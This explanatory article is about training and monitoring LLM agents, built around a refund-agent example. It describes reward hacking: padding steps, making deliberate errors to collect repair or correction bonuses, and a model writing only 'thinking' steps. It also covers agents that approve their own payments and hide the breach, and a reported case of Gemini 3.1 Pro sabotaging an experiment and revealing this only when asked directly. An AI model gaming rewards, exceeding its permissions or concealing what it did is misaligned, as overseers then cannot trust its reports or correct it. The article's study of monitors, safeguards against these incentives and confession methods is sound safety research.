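A refund agent could lengthen its prefix by looking up the customer's address, old messages and loyalty points before opening any order. It wouldn't benefit from this in the group of eight above, where each step before the error scores −0.20. On a harder task with one success in eight, the group average would probably be well below 0.5, so each extra lookup would have a positive score. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on hard tasks, where prefix rewards are most useful.

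*Cliff* mostly removes this incentive by setting the weight $\lambda$ to 0. Each correct step before an error in the refund group would score +0.52 with $\lambda$ at 1, compared with −0.15 with $\lambda$ at 0. Consistent with this, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in the experiments lengthened the average solution from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%.

Even with a zero weight, solutions were longer than the 1,279 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The extra length may come from the model getting further before its first mistake, rather than from padding. Han and colleagues found that in failed solutions, the correct share rose to about half early in training and then levelled off. If the model had mainly been learning to pad, the share would probably have kept rising.

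A solution that never finishes needs separate treatment, because the judge may find no error in it. Han and colleagues count any solution that hits the length limit as wrong from its first word. For an agent with a limited number of actions, the equivalent would be to give no prefix credit to a run that uses them all.

### Errors inside successful runs

Both methods give full credit to every step of a run that counts as successful. The judge in *Cliff* also reads solutions with the right final answer and can reject one that contains an undeniable error. But its instructions forbid flagging a failed attempt that the solver later corrects. The agent that opened order 4471, noticed the toaster and paid 60 euros should therefore get +0.62 for every step, including opening the wrong order.

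The methods differ when an agent recovers from one error and then fails because of another. Suppose it opens the wrong order, 4471, at step 2, switches to the correct one, 4417, at step 6, and then mistakenly types 600 euros. Under the same instruction, the judge in *Cliff* should mark the typing mistake as the first error and leave the earlier steps unpenalized. The PRM in VPPO has no such instruction, so if it flags step 2, opening the correct order gets the same penalty as typing 600.

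Giving recovered runs full credit does little harm while recovery is rare. In the group of eight, opening order 4471 still totals −2.27 under *Cliff* because two of the three agents that opened it failed. But if all three had recovered, seven of the eight runs would have succeeded, and ordinary GRPO would have scored every step in those seven runs +0.38, including opening the wrong order. As an agent gets better at recovering, training on final results does less to discourage the original error.

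One remedy is to compare two continuations from the same point. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews its own run, identifies the turn where it first went wrong, and restarts from there with written advice. Training changes only the behaviour after the restart point, and the advice doesn't appear in the training record. In the refund example, this method would compare opening 4471 with opening 4417 from the same account page and leave the first step unchanged. Shi and colleagues report relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other training methods. Part of the improvement may come from another change that gives successful runs up to three times their usual weight.

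### Exempting valid steps from the penalty

First-error scores still penalise every sound step after the mistake. If a step also appears in successful runs, such as looking up the refund method, its positive scores there offset the penalty. A correct policy check for the wrong amount happens only after the error, so it has less to offset the penalty.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, had a stronger reason to protect such steps. They train models on problems without an answer key by treating the most common of 64 answers as provisionally right. They use a different kind of training for solutions with that answer and penalise only the others, so sound work in a penalised solution gets no offsetting reward.

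They exempt half of each penalised solution. For each token $w_t$, they calculate

$$s_t = -\log \pi(w_t)\,\bigl(1 - \hat{H}_t\bigr)$$

Here $\pi(w_t)$ is the probability the model gave to token $w_t$, and $\hat{H}_t$ measures how spread out the model's probabilities were, from 0 when one token had all the probability to 1 when it was widely spread. The penalty applies only to tokens whose $s_t$ is at or above the median. Most of these are tokens the model gave a low probability when another token had a much higher one.

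In one geometry solution, the model writes that a side of a square is vertical, although the coordinates it gave make the side horizontal. The penalty applies to the words "which is vertical" and to the start of the conclusion drawn from them. The correct coordinates of a corner and the correct length of 6 are exempt because the same text could appear in a correct solution.

Removing the exemption lowered accuracy on three sets of competition problems, from 46.5% to 45.4%, from 31.6% to 29.5%, and from 54.7% to 50.0%. These drops are decent evidence that indiscriminate penalties damage useful skills, although the exemption also filters out some noise.

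The formula measures how surprising a token is, which is only a rough guide to whether it is valid. If the refund agent had been 95% sure of the number 4471, its original mistake would probably not be penalised. An unusual but correct step could be. Half of the tokens keep the penalty however many errors there are.

An overseer with premise labels could apply the idea more directly by penalising native errors and scoring inherited errors as zero. The agent would keep its habit of checking the refund policy, but nothing would discourage it from building on its first error. Once order 4471 is open, submitting the 40-euro refund follows from what the agent believes, so it would score zero, the same as stopping to ask the customer.

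A compromise is to exempt valid steps only while they are easy to undo. The table shows the penalties for the agent that pays 40 euros:

| Step | Penalise everything from the first error | Exempt all valid steps | Exempt valid steps that are easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Opens order 4471 | − | − | − |
| 3. Checks the policy for 40 euros | − | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Looks up the refund method | − | 0 | 0 |
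| 5. Drafts a 40-euro refund | − | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Submits 40 euros | − | 0 | − |

Training on the rewards in the last column teaches the agent to check before it moves money, without changing its intermediate skills. The agent still gets no positive reward for catching the mistake.

### Paying for repairs

Rewarding each repair to encourage recovery can also reward an agent for making errors on purpose. Suppose a developer deducts 0.2 points for each error and adds 0.5 for each repair. An agent that deliberately opens the wrong order and then the right one gains 0.3 points. Doing this four times adds 1.2 points, more than the 1 point it gets for completing the refund.

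Making the bonus smaller than the penalty solves this only if the overseer catches errors as reliably as repairs. With a bonus of 0.15, an accurately labelled detour costs the agent 0.05. If the overseer misses half of the errors but credits every repair, the detour earns 0.05 on average. Such a gap is plausible because agents often announce their repairs. (A bonus for admitting errors creates a similar incentive to have errors to admit.)

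The classic example of this kind of loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent riding a simulated bicycle was at first rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalized for moving away from it. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

Circling would have earned nothing if moving away had cost as much as moving closer paid. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general method in 1999, called *potential-based shaping*. The developer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

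$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

For the refund, the potential can be the chance of success, which is 0.82 both before the error at step 2 and after the repair at step 6. With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards for steps 2 to 6 are

$$-0.42 - 0.05 + 0 - 0.10 + 0.57 = 0$$

The repair still earns 0.57, but this only offsets what the agent has lost since the error. Repeating the detour a hundred times would also earn nothing overall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each detour would lose the agent about 0.04.

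Instead of the chance of success, the potential can be the probability that the agent's reasoning is free of unresolved errors, which Gan and colleagues' judge estimates. An overseer would then reward the change in that probability rather than each step labelled as a repair.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, prove that the method doesn't change the best plan, even when a language model supplies the potentials and gets them badly wrong. This is because the intermediate potentials cancel in a run's total, as they do for advantages, and the agent can't change the potential at the start. Poor potentials can only slow down learning. The researchers also checked this on a tiny task with three situations, where the best plan stayed the same under four sets of potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward.

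Their proof covers tasks without a fixed end, where discounting shrinks the last potential to zero. A refund task ends, so the developer should give every ending the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise an agent could gain reward by stopping wherever the judge's score is high. With a potential of zero at the end, paying the 60 euros scores 1 − 0.82 = +0.18, and giving up with the right order open scores −0.82.

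Because shaping leaves the best plan unchanged, it can't make the agent more careful than the reward for the final result already requires.

### Correction bonuses in language models

Language models have exploited bonuses of this kind. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes training in which a model answers, is challenged and then gives a final answer, with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer. The model made its first answer worse so that it had something to correct.

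They now check for this in every experiment, and first answers did not become less accurate in the reported runs. They treat first-answer accuracy only as a control, because it improved even in the version that didn't reward corrections. The final answer copied the challenger's 69% of the time without the reward and 39% to 42% of the time with it, so the gains don't seem to come from copying.

Another safeguard is to give bonuses only when the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, recommends this after a case in which a model kept earning points for good behaviour while its accuracy fell. The rule would stop a refund agent from collecting bonuses for repairs without ever paying the customer. It wouldn't stop deliberate detours, because an agent that takes four detours and then pays the customer 60 euros would still earn a reward of 2.2 instead of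 1.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method called SCoRe, in which a model answers each question twice. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second answer earns $r_2$ plus a bonus:

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

with $\alpha$ ideally above 1. Without the bonus, the model can score just as well in training by giving its best answer first and never changing it, so it doesn't learn to correct itself. The bonus becomes a heavy penalty if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

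Whether training rewards deliberate errors depends on which answer gets the credit. If the bonus affects only how the model writes its second answer, the model gains nothing from spoiling the first. If training credits both answers with the total, the model can gain from spoiling the first. The table shows this for $\alpha = 1.5$, assuming the first answer also earns $r_1$. The last column adds a further reward of $\alpha r_1$ for the first answer, in line with potential-based shaping.

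| First answer, second answer | Total with the correction bonus | Total with $\alpha r_1$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, right | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Right, wrong | −0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the correction bonus alone, the model earns the highest total by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. The extra reward makes two right answers the best outcome again. SCoRe instead guards against deliberate mistakes with an earlier training stage that teaches the model to improve its second answer while keeping its first answers close to the original model's.

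A developer can also reward only new progress. In *Erase to Improve* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2025), agents that search for evidence earn a reward when an intermediate answer comes closer to a reference answer than any earlier attempt. If the best match so far is 0.6, an agent that drops to 0.2 and climbs back to 0.6 earns no reward. The method doesn't penalize the drop, however, and it needs reference answers for the intermediate steps.

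*Stop Summation* (2025) tackles a related problem, which arises when a developer adds up a PRM's scores. A model trained on the sum learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper's alternative credits each step with the lowest score from that point to the end of the run:

$$G_t = \min(p_t, p_{t+1}, \dots, p_T)$$

In the example that the paper prints, this reduced the probability of the first wrong step the most.

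Each step's reward is the lowest score from that step onward. With the judge's scores from the 60-euro refund (0.95, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.95), the seven steps get 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.95. Opening the right order at step 6 gets 0.90 because the earlier error doesn't count against it. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so an agent gains nothing from padding or deliberate detours. But opening the account gets only 0.10, as if it were to blame for the wrong order that followed.

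### What agents learn from final results

Agents can learn to recover from errors without a specific bonus for recovery. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with rewards based only on final results, and compared its individual actions with those of the original model.

The researchers used two tasks on which they could score single actions reliably. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and a program can calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, an agent writes code over several turns, and tests show how much of the code works at each turn. Both models proposed 16 actions from each situation, and the researchers compared the average quality. They repeated the comparison in situations where they had just inserted a wrong action.

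| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in general where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an inserted error where it acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from an inserted error, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from an inserted error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training clearly improved the model's actions after an error, but its actions overall were no better than before and perhaps slightly worse. On the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.33 during training, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.10.

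We would expect this if better recovery weakens the pressure to avoid errors, as in the refund group where all three mistaken agents recovered. Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. The inserted errors may also be easier to notice than the agent's own, and larger models could behave differently.

The trained model also needs enough turns to recover. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer, its lead over the original model shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better.

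The pattern is more worrying where errors can't be undone. Suppose that before training, an agent picks the wrong order in 10 of 100 refunds and catches two of them, so eight customers get the wrong amount. After training, it picks the wrong order in 12 of 100 but catches nine, so only three customers do. If the refund system instead pays as soon as the agent selects an order, the original agent makes 10 wrong payments and the trained one makes 12, even though the trained agent had the higher success rate in testing.

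Rewards for single steps can help if they are accurate. On FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move kept performance more stable when the agent had few turns. On BFCL, which has no exact step values, two methods that assign credit in more detail did no better than GRPO under tight limits. Zhu and colleagues also found that varying the number of turns during training improved results across different limits and reduced the decline in single actions.

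Developers can also make actions irreversible in training if they are irreversible in deployment. If a submitted refund is final in training, a run with a wrong refund fails whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent then loses little reward for opening the wrong order as long as it checks before submitting the refund, but it can lose the whole reward if it submits without checking.

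## Monitoring an agent after it has made an error

An overseer watching a run as it happens has to act before knowing how it will end, so some definitions meant for finished runs don't work. A decisive error, for instance, exists only in a run that has failed. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as contributing to a failure only if the agent doesn't correct it later, which nobody can know when the error happens.

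A partial run gives only limited warning of failure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, measured how often various methods rate a failing run as riskier than a successful one, where guessing would score 0.5. From partial runs, the methods scored between 0.534 and 0.818 on coding tasks and between 0.541 and 0.645 on customer-service tasks. The best scores on finished runs were only slightly higher, at 0.850 and 0.665. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in interpreting the record, not in missing its end. (The scores for partial runs are averages over four points, including the end of the run, which flatters them a little.)

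### One error, thirteen alarms

Suppose the refund agent opens order 4471 by mistake and then takes twelve more steps that all use the toaster's price. The number of alarms depends on the labelling rule behind them:

| Rule | Alarms for the error and its twelve dependent steps | Once the agent opens the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the first error | 13 | Alarms continue |
| Wrong until recovery | 13 | Alarms stop |
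| Judged on its own premises | 1, then silence | Still silence |
| Grouped by error | 1 incident, which stays open | The incident closes |

A person who gets thirteen alarms is likely to think there are thirteen problems, and will soon start ignoring the alarms. Silence after the first alarm is also risky, because the person can't tell whether the agent has fixed the error or is about to pay the wrong amount. If the monitor misses the original mistake and then assumes each later step's premises are true, it has no second chance to catch the mistake. Flagging every step that depends on the mistake gives it twelve more chances, although a monitor that mistakes the toaster's order for the right one will probably pass all twelve steps.

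Grouping alarms by incident avoids both problems. Duan and colleagues label failed repairs as part of the original error and a relapse as a new one, and the same convention works for live alarms. The record of each incident should include where the error began, what the agent wrongly believes, which steps depend on that belief, and what would show that the incident is over. The monitor should alert the overseer again only when the stakes rise. In the run with the 40-euro payment, it would send one alert at step 2 and another just before the payment at step 6.

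*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows only one alarm per run. After each step, a small language model reads the run so far and either lets it continue or stops it, naming the decisive error and the agent responsible. The researchers removed successful runs with hidden mistakes from the training data, because such runs would teach the model to ignore warning signs. They also inserted errors into good runs, but discarded the cases where the agents recovered. The training data therefore contained few, if any, examples of an agent repairing a mistake, so the model will probably stop some runs that would have ended well.

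False alarms add up over a long run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, about 40% of flawless 50-step runs will trigger at least one alarm. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts false alarms by run. Its monitor estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, and raises an alert when the estimate first reaches a threshold. With the threshold set so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger an alert, the monitor caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. In one 20-step run, an agent was trying to fix a phone that couldn't send picture messages. The monitor raised the alert at step 13, while the agent was still repeating repairs that left the network mode wrong.

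### What a short window misses

Some monitors read only the latest part of a run. The monitor in *Sentry* gets the task objective, the current action and the five most recent cycles of reasoning, action and observation. When the agent submits the payment in the six-step refund, those cycles still include the page that shows the toaster.

Two extra lookups before the payment would push that page out of the window. Suppose the draft lists only an amount, and the monitor's task description is only "refund the damaged item". The monitor then sees 40 euros in both the notes and the draft, and a policy that allows that amount. Submitting the draft looks sensible because nothing the monitor can see contradicts it.

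Giving the monitor a longer memory doesn't reliably solve this. The monitor that Huang and colleagues built keeps a running summary of the whole run. It ranked risky situations better than a version without sequential memory on two benchmarks, by 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points, but worse on the other two, by 2.4 and 1.8. A summary can also lose important details. This monitor represents each step as weighted word counts, with a vocabulary fixed during training, so it probably couldn't distinguish order 4471 from order 4417.

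A more direct solution is to keep a short list of the facts the agent relies on, with the source of each and whether anyone has checked it. The entry "order 4471, from step 2, not compared with the customer's message" would stay on the list however many steps followed. The monitor could check it before the payment without rereading the whole run.

### How often agents recover without help

When a monitor finds an error, the overseer has to decide whether to step in. The best evidence on what happens if the overseer doesn't comes from Duan and colleagues, who labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs for the ReInBench dataset. Agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks.

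| Agent's model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors the agent recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

Factors other than task type may explain the gap between desktop and web tasks. The web agent used a different model and different software, and its records contained no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder to confirm.

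When agents recovered, they took a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents that visibly noticed a mistake typically did so within about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied much more.

Recovering from every error went with finishing the task. Among 727 runs that contained errors, the completion rates were:

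| Errors the agent recovered from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

A run counts as a partial recovery only if it contains at least two errors, so the partial-recovery group probably includes more of the hard tasks. These figures therefore don't show that partial recovery is useless.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. This is weak evidence of learning, because an agent that has fixed one error of a certain type may already have been good at fixing that type.

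The researchers built a predictor called ReCoF to help an overseer decide whether to wait or intervene. It takes as input the task and up to five steps, ending at the error. Several classifiers, trained on the text and screenshots of past errors, each estimate the chance that the agent won't recover. A language model makes its own yes-or-no prediction, which changes how much weight each classifier gets. The table shows the results on 238 test errors from desktop tasks. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to errors that agents recover from and those they don't.

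| Agent's model | Lasting errors that ReCoF caught | Its warnings that were right | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 69.6% | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 72.2% | 74.2 | 72.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | 71.1% | 73.0 | 61.7 |

An overseer who relied on ReCoF would not act on between a quarter and two-fifths of the lasting errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF outperformed simply asking a language model by less than the variation between repeated training runs. ReCoF was also given the location of the error in the test, whereas a live monitor has to find it first.

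The study has other limits. All four models are well behind current ones, which may make fewer errors and recover from more of them. Recovery is correlated with completing the task but may not cause it, since easy tasks make both more likely. Most importantly, Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in any run, so they can't say whether helping would have worked better than waiting.

### When to wait and when to step in

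A simple rule compares the expected loss from waiting with the cost of stepping in. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent won't recover, $L$ the loss if it doesn't, and $c$ the cost of intervening, including staff time and any disruption to the run. The overseer should intervene if

$$q\,L > c$$

For desktop tasks, $q$ is about 0.452. Set the cost of intervening at 1:

- **Loss of 2:** the expected loss is 0.452 × 2 = 0.90, so the overseer should wait.
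- **Loss of 5:** the expected loss is 0.452 × 5 = 2.26, so the overseer should step in.

The two options are equally good when the loss is about 2.2. With the recovery rate from the web tasks, $q$ is 0.672, and the overseer should step in even when the loss is 2.

Whether the overseer should intervene can change while it waits. The agent will recover from about 55 of 100 desktop errors. The median recovery takes two steps, so at least half of the 55 are fixed by then. That leaves at most 27 errors that the agent will still fix and 45 that it won't, so $q$ has risen to at least 62%. With a loss of 2, the expected loss is now about 1.25, so the overseer should wait for two steps and then intervene.

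This rule assumes that help always works and never does harm. If $p_1$ is the chance of recovery with help and $p_0$ the chance without it, a better version is

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,L > c$$

*Sentry* estimates the probability of recovery with and without intervention. At 200 points where the system chose to intervene, the researchers ran two copies of the agent from the same state, one with guidance and one without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with guidance and 33.5% of those without. Given this difference of 27 percentage points, intervening is worthwhile only if the loss from failing to recover is more than 3.7 times the loss from intervening. The simpler rule would have set this threshold at 1.5 times.

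Guidance can also turn a success into a failure. The guided copy got a better final score in 74 of the 200 pairs and a worse one in 25, and the other 101 pairs tied. When the system intervened without checking whether the agent needed help, the average reward on a simulated shopping site was 0.136, compared with 0.170 for an agent with no help.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) by introducing a known error. Their agent carried out household tasks in a text simulation. At one point they showed it either the correct observation or one from two actions earlier. They then continued each run twice, once normally and once with an extra instruction to look around again. When the observation was out of date, looking again rescued 17 of 106 tasks and ruined 10. When the observation was correct, looking again rescued 2 and ruined 6.

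They also trained a rule for deciding when to look again. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ now standing for the chance of completing the task without and with the intervention, the rule scores an intervention as

$$u = (1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\,p_0\,(1-p_1)$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, this equals $p_1 - p_0$. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to ruining a run that was going well. For example, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 scores +0.10 with $\lambda$ at 1 but −0.10 with $\lambda$ at 2, the value Xiao and colleagues chose. The rule also requires signs of an error and a minimum risk of failure before intervening. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, it intervened in 16.3% of runs, rescued 11 runs and ruined two. It never intervened when the observation was correct.

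A high recovery rate after an intervention is hard to interpret without such a comparison. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sends guidance to coding agents when they drift from instructions, get stuck in loops or misuse tools. Agents recovered in 90.93% of the runs with exactly one intervention. However, an agent that keeps misbehaving tends to trigger a second intervention, which removes its run from that group. Some agents had also recovered before the guidance arrived.

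Their live trial, which split users into two groups, is better evidence. Guidance reduced the share of failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session. These gains are real but much smaller than one would expect from the 90.93%.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Waiting is the wrong default when the next action is irreversible. The 54.8% recovery rate includes recoveries that came many steps after the error. If the refund agent is about to submit a refund of 40 euros and the payment is final, it has to correct the error before submitting. The chance of that is much lower than 54.8%, and the loss is greater than it would be if the payment could be reversed.

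The overseer can hold the action without taking over the task. Comparing the order with the customer's message takes only seconds. If the two don't match, the overseer can tell the agent to check the order or hand the case to a person. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) developed a method that inserts a recovery plan into a customer-service agent's reasoning, and they included internal error reports and handovers in it. However, they studied ambiguous and unsupported requests from users, not the agent's own mistakes.

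The check also has to finish before the action does. The system that Nanda and colleagues describe runs alongside the agent and never makes it wait. This suits code edits, which a developer can reverse, but a warning about a refund might arrive after the money has gone. It is sensible to let the agent continue with lookups and drafts while the monitor works, but to make it wait for the result before payments, deletions and messages to customers.

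### After a breach of permission

In the examples so far, the agent wanted the right outcome but was wrong about the facts. A breach of permission is different. Suppose again that refunds above 50 euros need a manager's approval. The agent opens the right order but fills in the approval itself, then submits a 60-euro refund, files a tidy record and sends the customer a polite confirmation.

All of that later work is competent, but it also extends the breach and leaves a tidy record that hides it. Most of the steps would pass a test of conditional correctness, and a monitor that predicts failure would predict that the task will succeed. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five explicit rules and found violations in 21 of the runs.

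The overseer should check whether the agent stopped, disclosed what it had done, and repaired the effects. Waiting for the agent to recover makes little sense here, because it may not think there is anything to recover from.

| What the agent does after filling in the approval | Stopped? | Disclosed? | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits 60 euros and records the refund as approved | No | No | No |
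| Submits 60 euros and notes that no manager approved it | No | Yes | No |
| Deletes the approval without comment, then asks the manager | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deletes the approval, tells the manager what happened and waits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent that deletes the approval without comment corrects the record but also removes the evidence of its error. An overseer who gave it full credit for recovery would also be rewarding it for hiding the error.

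The overseer often can't tell whether a breach was deliberate. The agent may have made an unauthorised payment because it misread the limit as 500 euros. In either case, the overseer can first stop the payment and ask about it. The agent's intent matters more afterwards, when the overseer decides how far to trust its other work.

Asking an agent directly can reveal what it hasn't volunteered. Anthropic describes test runs in which AI models objected to an experiment they were supposed to carry out. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the vectors the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only when asked directly to confirm what it had done. Several other models made unauthorised changes but disclosed them. For the refund, "Which manager approved this, and when?" is a better question than "Did everything go well?" because the overseer can check the answer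 against the manager's own records.

### Rewarding honest admissions separately

If admitting an error lowers an agent's reward for the task, training teaches the agent to keep quiet about its errors. But a bonus for admissions, like one for repairs, can encourage mistakes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid both problems. After the model answers, it writes a separate confession that lists the instructions it was given, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score affects only how the model learns to write confessions, and the confession does not change the reward for the answer.

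The model can also earn reward by accurately reporting that it followed its instructions, so it doesn't need to break a rule first. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real informant, the model also keeps whatever it gained from the bad behaviour. The method makes breaches visible but doesn't discourage them, so developers still need a penalty based on other evidence.

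OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken instructions in half of the cases, it would have left about 9% of its violations unreported.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. This suggests that admitting a violation was easier than inventing a convincing denial. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and a more capable model might find denial easier.

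Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to breaches than to honest errors. An agent can report that it filled in a manager's approval, but it can't report that order 4471 is the wrong one while it still believes the order is right. A small reproduction by abhishuoza, with models of about 8 billion parameters, likewise found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work.

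A related method trains models on short conversations in which they sometimes give a false answer and then admit it when asked. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) reports that questioning models trained this way detected hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, while the untrained model lied and scored 0. However, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the training led models to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training conversations. One likely reason is that the conversations contain the lies as well as the admissions. A developer who trains an agent on examples of breaches followed by confessions should therefore check that it doesn't also learn to commit the breaches.
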